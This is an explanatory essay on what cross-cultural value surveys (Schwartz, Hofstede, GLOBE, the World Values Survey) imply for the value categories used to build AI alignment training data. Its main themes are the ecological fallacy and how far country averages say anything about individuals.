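# What cross-cultural value surveys imply for the value categories used in AI alignment data

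## Value surveys and alignment data

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. For language models, which produce text by predicting which words come next, much of that effort goes into building datasets of requests and answers from which the models learn how to respond. Many of these datasets sort their contents by values such as benevolence, tradition or fairness. The team building such a dataset has to decide which values to include, how to define them and whose judgements to collect. The resulting list of values and definitions is a value taxonomy, and each value on it is a value dimension.

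For more than half a century, psychologists who compare cultures have faced the same decisions as people who build alignment datasets. They have surveyed hundreds of thousands of people and made mistakes that a dataset builder could easily repeat.

### What counts as a value

The American social psychologist Milton Rokeach treated values as beliefs about which end states (such as a world at peace) or ways of behaving (such as honesty or obedience) are desirable. Building on his work, the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1994) defined values in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. People use them to judge actions, events and one another. Security and independence are values under this definition. Thirst is not, because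 it is a bodily need that involves no belief about what is desirable, and neither is a preference for blue ties, because it applies only to ties.

The two men disagree about whether ways of behaving count as values alongside goals. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, finds no good conceptual or empirical reason to count them. The difference matters little for sorting training data, because on either view a value is a broad goal or standard that a person treats as important and uses to guide choices.

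Norms and attitudes are narrower than values. A norm is a shared expectation about how to act in some situation, for instance that grown children visit their parents on holidays. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something specific, and it usually relates to several values. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, cites the European Social Survey, in which more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more weight to universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone and of nature) or to hedonism tended to agree, while those who gave more weight to conformity or tradition tended to disagree.

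Inferring a value from an attitude is therefore risky. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart's short set of questions asks people to choose the most important goals for their country, and one option is protecting freedom of speech. Someone who picks it is probably tolerant and open to ideas, but Schwartz points out that an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government might pick it too. The wording of the options also matters. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people who counted as materialists changed substantially, and whether it rose or fell depended on whether inflation or unemployment was the main problem at the time.

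A preference for one answer over another is even narrower than an attitude. A person comparing two answers from a language model may prefer one for its advice, length or tone, or because they noticed a factual error in the other. Requests are also at least as specific as Inglehart's options, so the values that labellers seem to hold could shift with the topics of the requests.

### The main survey programmes

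In the Rokeach Value Survey, people rank each of two lists of 18 values in order of importance. Family security is on one list and obedience is on the other. Rokeach assembled the items from the literature, from words for personality traits and from interviews in Michigan. The survey describes individual people, though he hoped it would eventually allow comparison between countries. Schwartz considers it too abstract for the less educated members of a representative sample, and notes that it omits tradition and power.

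The Schwartz Value Survey replaced ranking with rating. It is meant for individuals, who rate each of 56 values as a guiding principle in their own life, from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important) and −1 (opposed to my values). Each value has a short gloss, such as "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)", and together the items represent ten broad values. Schwartz prefers ratings partly because they let people give two values equal weight or reject a value outright, which matters when one culture prizes what another condemns. Between 1988 and 1993, he and his collaborators surveyed 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Schoolteachers made up 41 of the samples and university students 42, so most respondents were fairly well educated.

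Because people with little schooling found that format hard, Schwartz also developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who tries to follow the customs of their religion or family, and respondents say how similar that person is to them, so the questionnaire never asks about values directly. The European Social Survey has used a version with 21 portraits since 2002. According to GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the scale, the 2012 round included 54,673 randomly selected people aged 15 and over in 29 countries. This questionnaire also describes individuals.

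Geert Hofstede's data come from surveys that IBM ran between 1967 and 1973, asking its employees around the world about their work. Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who had helped to set up the surveys, later analysed more than 100,000 of the questionnaires. A typical question, reproduced in the online Geert Hofstede exhibition, asks how important it is to have a job that family and friends respect. IBM wanted a management tool, and nobody designed the questions to describe nations. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls struggling for a long time to analyse the answers person by person before he found that they made much more sense as country averages. Secretaries and engineers gave different answers, but both groups' answers put the countries in the same order. His dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (roughly, how far people accept inequality of power),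 therefore describe countries.

The American management scholar Robert House founded the research programme GLOBE in 1991. It began as a study of leadership and later expanded to the cultures of organizations and societies. Its societal culture scores describe countries. GLOBE's *An overview of the 2004 study* reports a sample of over 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures. GLOBE uses two forms of question, one about how a society is and one about how it should be. For example, the published items include a scale from obeying leaders without question to questioning them. Managers mark where followers in their society are on this scale, and then where followers should be.

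Hofstede (2006), in *What did GLOBE really measure?*, doubts that a first-line manager in a food company can compare their society with others. He also distinguishes the desired, what people personally want, from the desirable, what they think they ought to want. He says his own IBM questions mostly captured the desired, while GLOBE's "should be" questions mostly captured the desirable. The same distinction applies to instructions for labellers, since there is no reason to expect the same reply to "Which answer would you rather receive?" and "Which answer should an assistant give?"

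The World Values Survey is the largest of these programmes and the closest to an opinion poll. Interviewers visit people at home. According to WVS Indonesia, the survey's Indonesian branch, samples must represent a country's adult population, normally from the age of 18. The survey and its sister project, the European Values Study, interviewed more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions between 2017 and 2022, according to the European project's *New dataset versions*. The World Values Survey started its eighth wave in January 2024.

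Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel used individuals' answers to ten of its questions to draw the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries, not individuals, on two axes. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* lists several of the questions: how important God is in the respondent's life, whether abortion can be justified, and how proud the respondent is of their nationality. By Schwartz's standard, the questions on abortion and national pride measure attitudes.

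### How a model learns from examples

A user might ask, "My parents want me to take over the family shop, but I would rather study in another city. What should I do?" Answer A advises the user to find out what the shop means to the parents and look for a way to keep it in the family. Answer B advises the user to apply to the university and tell the parents plainly that the decision is made.

If a team stores the request with answer A as an example reply, the pair is one item of instruction data. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on many such items. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the words of answer A become more probable after this request. With enough varied examples, the model learns the general manner of the answers and applies it to requests it has never seen. Because this training doesn't use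 answer B, it gives the model no signal that B is worse.

A preference pair consists of a request, two answers and a label marking which answer is preferred. This is closer in one respect to Rokeach's ranking than to Schwartz's rating, because the labeller has to choose even if both answers seem equally good or bad, and the label alone does not record how strong the preference was.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford University published in 2023, trains a model on such pairs directly. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training and compares the two. Write p(A) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, and p₀(A) for the probability under the frozen copy. If A is the preferred answer, training tries to make this quantity small:

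loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] )

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. At the start the model and its copy agree, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then makes A four times as probable and B half as probable, the bracket becomes log 8, about 2.08, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.59. The loss falls whenever the ratio of A's probability to B's rises relative to the same ratio in the frozen copy.

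The DPO formula has no term for values. If the preferred answer A is more respectful than answer B and also longer, DPO rewards every difference between them, including length. A value taxonomy can influence the model only through the choice of requests, the content of the answers and the label on each pair.

### Where a taxonomy enters the data

The most familiar use is labelling existing examples. Suppose the team wants to tag both answers to the shop request with Schwartz's ten values. Answer B fits self-direction well enough, since that value includes independent thought and choosing one's own goals. Answer A is harder to label. It probably belongs under conformity, where Schwartz puts "honoring parents and elders", though most labellers would probably call it traditional. In Schwartz's overview, conformity means deferring to people one deals with often, such as parents, teachers and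 bosses, while tradition means deferring to religious and cultural customs. Answer A also partly fits benevolence, which covers the welfare of people close to oneself, and security, which includes the security of the family.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Schwartz treats his ten values as convenient divisions of a continuum and expects neighbours like conformity and tradition to overlap. It would be more serious if a labeller chose stimulation for answer A. The team also has to decide whether a tag describes the request, an answer or the difference between two answers, because the shop request involves several values and favours none.

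Once requests are tagged, the team can use the tags to choose a sample. For example, it might want 500 requests for each value from a pool of 10,000. If labellers tagged the shop request as tradition, and only 200 requests have that tag, it is certain to be included. If they tagged it as conformity, and 2,000 requests have that tag, it has a one in four chance. A doubtful distinction between two neighbouring definitions can therefore determine whether the model is trained on a family quarrel over a shop. A team that takes requests as they come is also making a choice, because it accepts whatever mix of values its users bring.

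If the pool has too few examples, a team can have a language model write more. The prompt might give the definition of tradition and ask for a request in which tradition conflicts with self-direction, with one answer for each side. The wording of the definition matters much more here than it does in labelling. A model given Schwartz's full text, which refers to customs and religion, may well produce a dispute about a wedding ceremony, whereas a model given only the word "tradition" relies on its learned associations and could produce the shop request. The preference label can also change its meaning. If the team wants data that favour tradition, it can decide in advance to mark the tradition answer as preferred, and the label then records that instruction rather than anyone's judgement of the answers.

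After training, the team gives the new model the shop request, which it kept out of the training data, and a person or a second model labels the value the reply favours. Repeating this over many requests yields a profile, for example that 60 per cent of the replies to family conflicts lean towards conformity. The profile is only as accurate as the definitions used to label the replies. If the team uses the same automatic labeller to pick the training examples and to score the result, any error in that labeller affects both steps. For example, if it labels polite replies as conformist, it would select polite answers for training, the model would learn to be polite, and its conformity score would rise.

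It also matters whether the borrowed dimensions were built to describe individuals or countries. Schwartz's ten values come from research on what matters to individuals, so one person's dilemma about a shop is at least the sort of case they were meant to describe. A team could also score the reply on Hofstede's individualism, where answer B would presumably come out as the more individualist of the two, but Hofstede derived that dimension from country averages. In the BBVA OpenMind essay, he calls it a common error to apply such dimensions to individuals within a society. Answers to the questions that define such a dimension correlate across countries but usually not across individuals, where the relationship may even reverse.

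## Why patterns among countries need not hold among people

The best-known reversal of this kind concerns illiteracy in the United States. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used the 1930 census to compare birthplace and illiteracy among people aged ten and over. About 9.9 per cent of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1 per cent of the native-born, which is a correlation of +0.118 on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no relationship. But across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of people who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.526. States with a larger share of immigrants tended to have a smaller share of illiterate people.

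Both results are correct. Immigrants had mostly settled in the North and West, where nearly everyone could read. Robinson's counts put illiteracy at 3.6 per cent in New England and 1.1 per cent in the Pacific states. To save space, he omits five of the Census Bureau's nine divisions, including the whole South, but subtraction gives a combined rate of 5.8 per cent for those five. Illiterate native-born southerners raised the rate in states with hardly any immigrants, so someone who had only the state percentages would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives.

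Sometimes a correlation among groups has the same sign as the correlation among individuals and differs only in size. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 among states and 0.946 among the nine divisions.

Percentages for a state or region show how many people have each of two characteristics, but not how many have both. New England had 76,000 Black residents aged ten and over, and 244,000 residents of all races in that age group were illiterate. The number who were both Black and illiterate could have been anywhere from zero to 76,000, and the census counted 4,000. The correlation among individuals depends on that overlap, which the percentages don't give. Country averages for values have the same limitation. If a country scores high on both tradition and benevolence, the people who care most about tradition may or may not be the ones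 who care most about benevolence.

### How the correlations fit together

Robinson also gave an equation that links the correlation among groups to the correlation among individuals. With countries as the groups, it can take this form:

r_total = η_x·η_y·r_between + √((1−η_x²)(1−η_y²))·r_within

Here x and y are people's scores on two values. r_total is the correlation across everyone, r_between is the correlation between country averages, with larger countries counting for more, and r_within is the correlation among people of the same country, pooled over all countries. The country share of variance of x, written η_x², is the fraction of the variance in people's scores on x that their country accounts for. η_y² is the same for y, and η_x and η_y are the square roots. Both shares would be 0 if every country had the same averages, so r_total would depend only on r_within, and both would be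 1 if all the people in each country gave identical answers, so r_total would depend only on r_between.

Take ambition and helpfulness as the two values, with invented figures. Country accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in each. Countries that score high on ambition also score high on helpfulness, with r_between at +0.8, but within any one country the more ambitious people tend to be a little less helpful, with r_within at −0.3. Then

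r_total = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = 0.08 − 0.27 = −0.19

The two values rise together across countries but oppose each other among people. The strong correlation between countries has little weight in the total correlation because only a tenth of the variance is between countries. With these correlations, that share would have to exceed 27 per cent before the total became positive. For a question about people in one country, such as whether ambitious Brazilians are less helpful than other Brazilians, the total correlation of −0.19 is the wrong figure because it includes differences between countries. The pooled correlation within countries, −0.3, is closer, though Brazil may differ from the average country.

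Reversals like this also occur in real data. *Introduction to Multilevel Analysis* (Snijders, 2009) describes a study of 260 bank employees in 31 work groups. Across all employees, control over one's own work was almost unrelated to symptoms of poor psychological health (−0.05). Within groups, employees with more control tended to have fewer symptoms (−0.19), but groups with more control on average tended to have more symptoms (+0.31).

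The groups had only 4 to 15 members, so each group's average depended partly on who happened to be in it. Snijders calls this spillover, and after allowing for it he estimates the underlying correlation between groups at +0.67. Spillover is negligible in a survey with 1,000 respondents per country, but it would be a serious problem in a dataset with five labellers per country. If differences between countries truly accounted for 10 per cent of the variance among labellers, nearly two thirds of the variance among the country averages would come from which labellers happened to be chosen.

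Correlations between groups also tend to be larger than correlations between people, because averaging cancels out much of what makes individuals differ. Robinson found that these correlations usually grow further as small areas merge into bigger ones, as they did when he grouped states into divisions. For the same reason, sorting countries into a few cultural regions and correlating the regional averages should produce large correlations.

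### What a 10 per cent country share looks like

A country share is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into a gap between two populations. Suppose two countries of equal size differ on one value. Measure scores in units of the standard deviation within each country, so that the within-country variance is 1, and call the gap between the two averages d. Each average is then d/2 away from the overall mean, which makes the variance between countries d²/4, and the country share is

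η² = (d²/4) / (d²/4 + 1)

Setting this to 0.1 gives d = 2/3, so the averages are about 0.67 within-country standard deviations apart. If scores follow a bell curve in each country, the two curves overlap by about 74 per cent. A random person from the higher country outscores a random person from the lower one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the countries were identical.

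A difference of 0.67 is medium to large by the usual conventions in psychology. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, argue that such labels make groups sound further apart than they are. They compared pairs of 60 countries in the World Values Survey on 22 variables, including Schwartz's ten values. The average gap was 0.39 standard deviations, and the average overlap was 84 per cent. Ten per cent is therefore a reasonable figure for a worked example, since it would produce an average gap of about 0.38 across many countries whose averages also follow a bell curve. Surveys have found a smaller share for many values.

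Some gaps between countries are much larger than the average. On the acceptability of things like abortion and homosexuality, the two most distant countries overlapped by only 6 per cent, with Pakistan at one end of the scale and the Netherlands and Sweden at the other. These are attitudes, however, not broad values. The survey also measured each of Schwartz's values with a single question, and random error in the answers counts as difference between people, so a longer questionnaire would probably show somewhat less overlap on the values themselves. A person's country is still a weak guide to their values, but Hanel and colleagues found that countries differed more than any other groups they compared. Women and men overlapped by 97 per cent on average, and income groups by 96 per cent.

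### Three ways to go wrong

Using country averages to infer how two values are related among individuals is an example of the ecological fallacy. In *Fashion founded on a flaw* (2013), the management scholar Brendan McSweeney credits the name to Selvin, who used it in a 1958 critique of Durkheim's work on suicide, and notes that people knew of the problem well before then. Snijders summarises a newer example from a study of American elections by Andrew Gelman and colleagues. Richer states have more Democratic voters, yet richer individuals vote more Republican, so inferring individual votes from state averages would wrongly suggest that richer people lean Democratic.

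The atomistic fallacy is inferring a pattern among groups from a pattern among individuals. A pollster commits it by expecting rich states to lean Republican because richer people do. Klein and Kozlowski (2000) warn that a relationship found at one level may be stronger, weaker or reversed at another. The atomistic fallacy is easier to overlook than the opposite error, partly because Robinson succeeded in warning people about inferring from groups to individuals. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a belief among epidemiologists that associations between individuals are inherently closer to the truth than associations between groups. According to Harvard Medical School, researchers at Harvard's School of Public Health who went back to Robinson's study accept his calculations but think that others have read too much into them. Some causes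 operate on whole groups. For example, how much schooling a state provided in 1930 affected who could read there, and data on individuals can't show this effect if they leave out each person's state.

Assigning a group's average to one of its members is also an error. This error, long known as the fallacy of division, involves only one variable, whereas the ecological fallacy concerns the relationship between two. McSweeney uses "ecological fallacy" for both. His example is the inference that any Japanese person is collectivist because Japan is supposedly a collectivist country. He also retells a story in which the chairman of Daimler-Chrysler refused to send a Japanese manager to run a plant in India, where most of the workers were Muslims, because he believed that "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" did not go together.

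Researchers commonly infer people's values from their country, a practice that Oyserman and Uskul (2008), in *Individualism and collectivism*, call "applying Hofstede". A researcher picks two countries that are far apart in Hofstede's ranking and treats participants from one as individualists and those from the other as collectivists. If the two groups behave differently, the researcher attributes the difference to individualism, although any two countries differ in many other ways. The assumption about the country may also be wrong. Oyserman and Uskul find that in studies that measured people's values directly, Japan generally does not show the expected pattern of low individualism and high collectivism.

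Unlike in these cases, a score sometimes means something different for a group than for a person. Schwartz borrows the example of a hung jury from an earlier author. The jury is indecisive as a group because its members are very decisive and disagree, so it can't reach a verdict. Its indecision lies in how the jurors' opinions fit together, and looking for it in any single juror would be a mistake. McSweeney cites Van de Vijver and Poortinga's distinction between a level error, which assigns a score from one level to another, and a structure error, which uses a concept at a level where it doesn't apply. Calling a juror indecisive because the jury is hung is a structure error, and measuring the jury more accurately would not fix it.

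The same problem could arise with values. If half the people in a country cared intensely about tradition and the other half rejected it, the country's average would be middling, but it would be wrong to describe the country or most of its inhabitants as indifferent to tradition.

### When a step between levels is justified

No inference across levels is needed if the data are at the same level as the question. Country averages are the right data for asking whether richer countries put less weight on security, but asking whether richer people do requires individual answers.

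Country-level percentages sometimes limit how individuals' values can combine. If 90 per cent of a country's people consider honesty important and 80 per cent consider freedom important, then at least 70 per cent consider both important. Such limits are useful when nearly everyone agrees, but not in a case like New England's, where the possible range ran from nobody to everybody.

Without individual answers, inferring a correlation among people from one among countries requires an assumption. Robinson worked out when the correlation between group averages would equal the correlation among individuals. If country accounts for the same share of the variation in both values, the two are equal only when the correlation within countries is also the same. He thought real data almost never met his conditions and concluded that one correlation could not substitute for the other. Checking the assumption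 requires individual answers, and anyone who has those can compute the individual correlation directly. The assumption is therefore mainly useful for extending a result to similar countries that publish only averages.

Election researchers often have the results for each district but not each voter's ballot, so they kept looking for other conditions. According to *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods*, Leo Goodman identified some within a few years of Robinson's paper. In its simplest form, his method assumes that members of a group behave the same way everywhere. If the illiteracy rate among natives had been the same in every state, and likewise among immigrants, researchers could have calculated both rates from the state percentages. But native illiteracy was much higher in the South, where few immigrants lived, so the method would have failed on Robinson's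 example.

A country average can also serve as a guess about a person when nothing else is known, provided that the guess comes with its margin of error. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, argue that describing national differences can help to predict how individuals vary. This holds up to a point. If country accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in scores, knowing someone's country reduces the typical error in guessing their score by only about 5 per cent.

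### What multilevel models add

Researchers who have individual answers from many countries can study both levels at once. A multilevel model splits each score into the country's average and the person's distance from that average, then estimates a separate effect for each part. For an attitude y and a value x, a simple version is

y_ij = a + b_w·(x_ij − x̄_j) + b_b·x̄_j + u_j + e_ij

The subscript i stands for a person and j for their country, and x̄_j is the average of x in that country. The coefficient b_w is how much the attitude differs between two people in the same country whose scores are one point apart, and b_b is how much it differs between two countries whose averages are one point apart. The constant a is a starting level, u_j is whatever else is particular to the country, and e_ij is whatever else is particular to the person. If b_w and b_b are equal, the same relationship holds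 at both levels. The commentator and the pollster in the election examples both assumed they were equal without checking. A fuller version lets b_w differ from country to country, because the relationship can run the other way in some countries without this being visible in a pooled figure.

*What Kinds of Value Motives* applied this approach to moral attitudes. Its 1,456 participants, from eight countries, rated values both as important to them personally and as things that people ought to value. Personal ratings of openness to change versus conservation predicted individuals' moral attitudes at both the individual and culture levels. Ratings of what people ought to value predicted them only at the culture level. What a person's society thought people should value seemed to matter, but the person's own view of what people should value did little to predict their attitudes. The researchers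 could see this difference only because they separated the levels. However, the culture-level result rests on just eight averages, so one unusual country could have changed it.

### From a user's country to a value label

Suppose a dataset records that the user who asked about the family shop is from country X. The team finds that X scores high on conformity in a table of national scores, so it labels the user "conformity". It then marks answer A, which looks for a way to keep the shop in the family, as the preferred answer for users from X. For users from country Y, which scores low, it marks answer B, which says to apply to the university.

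This is the fallacy of division, because the team has given one user the average of a whole country. If X and Y are like the two countries in the example above, and "conformity" means scoring above the midpoint between their averages, the label is right for about 63 per cent of people from X, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. The labels also remove all the variety within each country, so country accounts for 100 per cent of the differences between people, up from 10 per cent in the survey. A model trained on these preference pairs learns to give answer A when a user mentions X, whatever that user is like.

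The team could easily commit an ecological fallacy as well. If it noticed that countries that score high on conformity also score high on benevolence, it might also label the user "benevolence", even though the two values could be unrelated or negatively correlated among people in X. If the table contained Hofstede's individualism scores, the label would also be a structure error, because that dimension describes only countries.

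The team could still use the national score to check whether the labellers it recruited in X resemble the country's population, because that is a question about a group. For the person with the shop, the team has better evidence than the score, because the person wrote in their request that they would rather study in another city.

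## What multi-country surveys found among people and among countries

Schwartz arranges his ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. He derives the order from what people experience when they act on their values. Someone who pursues personal success (achievement) will often have less time for people who need help (benevolence), so it is hard to give both top priority. Stimulation and hedonism are easier to combine, since a night out can be both exciting and pleasant.

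The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so the first and last values are also adjacent. The third column shows how Schwartz and his colleagues divided the values when they refined the theory in 2012.

| Value | What a person who holds it wants | Narrower values in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
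| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of their society | Achievement |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability for themselves and society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | To keep religious and cultural customs | Tradition |
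| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of everyone and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

These are 17 of the 19 refined values. The other two are face (protecting one's public image), which lies between power and security, and humility, which lies between conformity and benevolence. According to *Measuring the refined theory of individual values* (2022), which covered 49 cultural groups, the newer questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two others in most. The values also fell in exactly the predicted order around the circle. Many studies still use the original ten because the large representative surveys measured those.

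On the circle, openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Conformity and tradition share one slice of the circle, so labellers could easily disagree about the family shop.

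### How multidimensional scaling produces the circle

Multidimensional scaling turns a table of correlations into a map. A researcher correlates people's ratings of every pair of items. The 56 items of the Schwartz Value Survey produce 1,540 correlations. A computer then places each item as a point on a flat surface and moves the points until items with high correlations are close together and items with low correlations are far apart. Value researchers mostly use a version in which only the order has to match, so the pair with the highest correlation should be the closest, the pair with the next highest should be the second closest, and so on. The researcher then checks whether the items written for each value occupy their own region and whether the regions follow the predicted order.

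A small example shows why the values need two dimensions. Suppose four groups of values, in the order self-transcendence, openness, self-enhancement and conservation, each correlate at −0.2 with their two neighbours and at −0.6 with their opposite. Each group must then be placed closer to its neighbours than to its opposite. On a line, the two end points are the furthest apart, so they would have to be opposites, say openness and conservation. The other two groups would lie between them. But those two are also opposites, and each would be closer to the other than to its neighbour at the far end of the line. The four groups do fit on the corners of a square, because its diagonals are longer than its sides.

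The method does not force values into a circle. If people's values fell into three unrelated clusters, the map would show three clumps. However, the map's orientation is arbitrary, and the boundaries between regions are partly arbitrary too, because items near the edge of one region may correlate almost as well with items in the next.

### Different dimensions among countries

Schwartz also mapped the value items using country averages, so that two items are close together if countries that rate one highly also rate the other highly. He divided this map into seven cultural orientations. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) summarises them as responses to three problems that every society faces.

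One problem is how individuals relate to their group. In an embedded culture, people find meaning through the group and its shared way of life, while a culture of autonomy encourages them to pursue their own ideas (intellectual autonomy) or pleasures (affective autonomy). Societies also have to get people to behave responsibly towards each other, either by teaching them to regard others as equals (egalitarianism) or by assigning them ranks and duties (hierarchy). The last problem is how people relate to the natural and social world, which they can try to fit into (harmony) or to change and control (mastery).

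Some value items are grouped differently among individuals than among countries. Among individuals, Schwartz places humility with tradition and authority with power, and a person who wants to command others is unlikely to value humility. Among countries, both items belong to hierarchy. A strongly hierarchical society needs some people to give orders and others to accept a modest place, so its average ratings for both items can be high.

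Hofstede's dimensions have no counterpart at the level of individuals. His essay for BBVA OpenMind lists six: individualism, power distance, uncertainty avoidance (how much stress a society feels about an unknown future), masculinity versus femininity (how it divides emotional roles between men and women), long-term versus short-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. The first four came from the IBM surveys.

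Hofstede measured uncertainty avoidance by asking employees how often they felt nervous at work, whether they thought company rules should never be broken, and how long they planned to stay. Countries with more nervous employees also tended to have more employees who insisted on the rules, but the nervous employees were not necessarily the strict ones. Hofstede explained such mismatches between country and individual patterns by saying that the individuals in a society often supplement each other.

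Adding up one person's answers to the three questions therefore need not measure anything about that person. Researchers have regularly scored individuals this way, with GLOBE's scales as well as Hofstede's. Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, point out that items in the two models that correlate among nations do not correlate in the same way among individuals or organizations. They object to how others use the scales, and Hofstede would agree with them. McSweeney goes further and doubts that IBM's staff could reveal national cultures at all. Hofstede had reasoned that employees of one company in similar jobs differ mainly in nationality. McSweeney replies that working for IBM, or being the kind of person IBM hired, could mean something different in each country.

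Value dimensions from different surveys can also match across countries but correlate only weakly across individuals. Schwartz's and Inglehart's structures share one dimension at the country level, but among 46,444 individuals, the highest correlation between Schwartz's conservation-versus-openness dimension and any direction on Inglehart's map was 0.24.

### Testing whether the two levels match

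Schwartz's two maps came from separate analyses, so how much they differed was unclear. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010) compared them directly in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* They used two sets of Schwartz Value Survey data, one from 53 countries and one from 66, and drew a map for each level. Because the orientation of such maps is arbitrary, they applied Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates, flips and resizes the maps until matching points are as close together as possible. The remaining distances show how far the structures differ.

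The value structures among people and among countries were substantially similar but not quite isomorphic. Schwartz was one of the researchers, so this result qualifies his earlier practice of treating the two levels separately. Part of the mismatch came from items that changed position between levels, as humility does in his two schemes, and part came from the small number of countries. With 53 countries, a true correlation of zero can come out between −0.27 and +0.27 by chance, whereas with tens of thousands of individuals it would stay within about 0.01 of zero. A country map drawn from such imprecise correlations will differ from the individual map even if the underlying structures are identical, so the true similarity is probably greater than the measured one.

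A team can use Schwartz's circle to describe either people or countries, since its overall shape is roughly right for both. It should still check any particular pair of values, because two maps of several dozen items can match well overall even when a few items differ considerably.

Beliefs seem to match less well than values. Kwok Leung, Michael Harris Bond and their colleagues developed the Social Axioms Survey to measure what people think the world is like, with statements such as "Powerful people tend to exploit others". They collected material from interviews, proverbs, newspapers and psychology papers in Hong Kong and Venezuela, and eventually reduced it to 60 items. People's answers formed five factors, or groups of items that go together:

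- social cynicism, a low opinion of human nature and institutions
- social complexity, the belief that there are many ways to reach a goal and that people behave inconsistently
- reward for application, the belief that effort pays
- religiosity, the belief that a supreme being exists and religion does good
- fate control, the belief that outside forces determine events

The team later analysed data from 41 cultures. The five factors appeared again among individuals, but the country averages produced only two. One, societal cynicism, closely resembled the individual factor. The other, which they called dynamic externality, combined items from the remaining four. Belief in effort and belief in fate are separate among individuals, but societies that score high on one tend to score high on the other. A taxonomy based on the country result would put both in a single category, so a labeller would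 have to give the same tag to an answer that recommends hard work and one that recommends accepting fate.

The result for countries is less certain than the result for individuals. An analysis of 60 items across 41 cultures has fewer data points than items, so a few unusual countries can change the factors. A 2015 study of 33 countries again found the five factors among individuals but got less consistent results among countries.

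### How much country accounts for

How much of the variance in values country accounts for is a separate question from how values are structured. The map of values among people could be identical to the map among countries even if country accounted for almost none of the differences between people.

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined three large datasets. The Schwartz Value Survey covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, the Portrait Values Questionnaire covered 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey covered 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries. All three showed more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important,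 and their ratings differed little. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that strong claims that culture determines people's values are wrong.

Only the conformity values showed the kind of pattern expected if a value reflects a shared national culture, where people within a country largely agree about the value and countries differ on it. In the family shop example, a user's country would therefore be a somewhat better clue to how much they value conformity than to how much they value benevolence or self-direction, though still not a good one.

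Each of the three datasets has a feature that could make countries look more alike than they are. Students and teachers may resemble their counterparts abroad more than general populations resemble each other, and 19 European countries cover only part of the world's variety. The World Values Survey avoids both problems, but it measures each value with a single question, which adds random differences between individuals. Because the weaknesses differ, the agreement among the three results is still fairly strong evidence.

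Published estimates of how much of the variation in survey answers lies between countries differ widely. Hofstede reported that country accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variance in answers to his IBM questions, and a later reanalysis of his data by Gerhart and Fang found 1 to 7 per cent, depending on the question. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80 per cent of the variation was within countries, which leaves about 20 per cent between them. For two countries of equal size, a share of 4.2 per cent corresponds to a gap of 0.42 standard deviations, and a random person from the higher-scoring country would outscore a random person from the lower-scoring one 62 per cent of the time. A share of 20 per cent corresponds to a gap of 1 standard deviation, and the person from the higher-scoring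 country would score higher 76 per cent of the time.

Measurement error probably explains some of the disagreement. Suppose country accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in a value, but 60 per cent of the variance in answers to a single question is random error. Country then accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance in the answers. Hofstede's figure is for single questions, while many later studies averaged several. The higher figure may also be somewhat inflated. If a study compares students in one country with managers in another, the difference between students and managers counts as a difference between countries.

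The share also depends on the topic. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025) calculated it for up to 243 questions, using answers from about 147,000 people in 88 countries. Country mattered a good deal for religious values, sexuality, social capital (such as trust in others) and beliefs about out-groups. Several of these topics concern attitudes or beliefs. Country mattered less for economic values, views of science and technology, and the qualities people want children to have. A dataset full of requests about religion and sex would therefore show larger national differences than one about careers, even if the same people labelled both.

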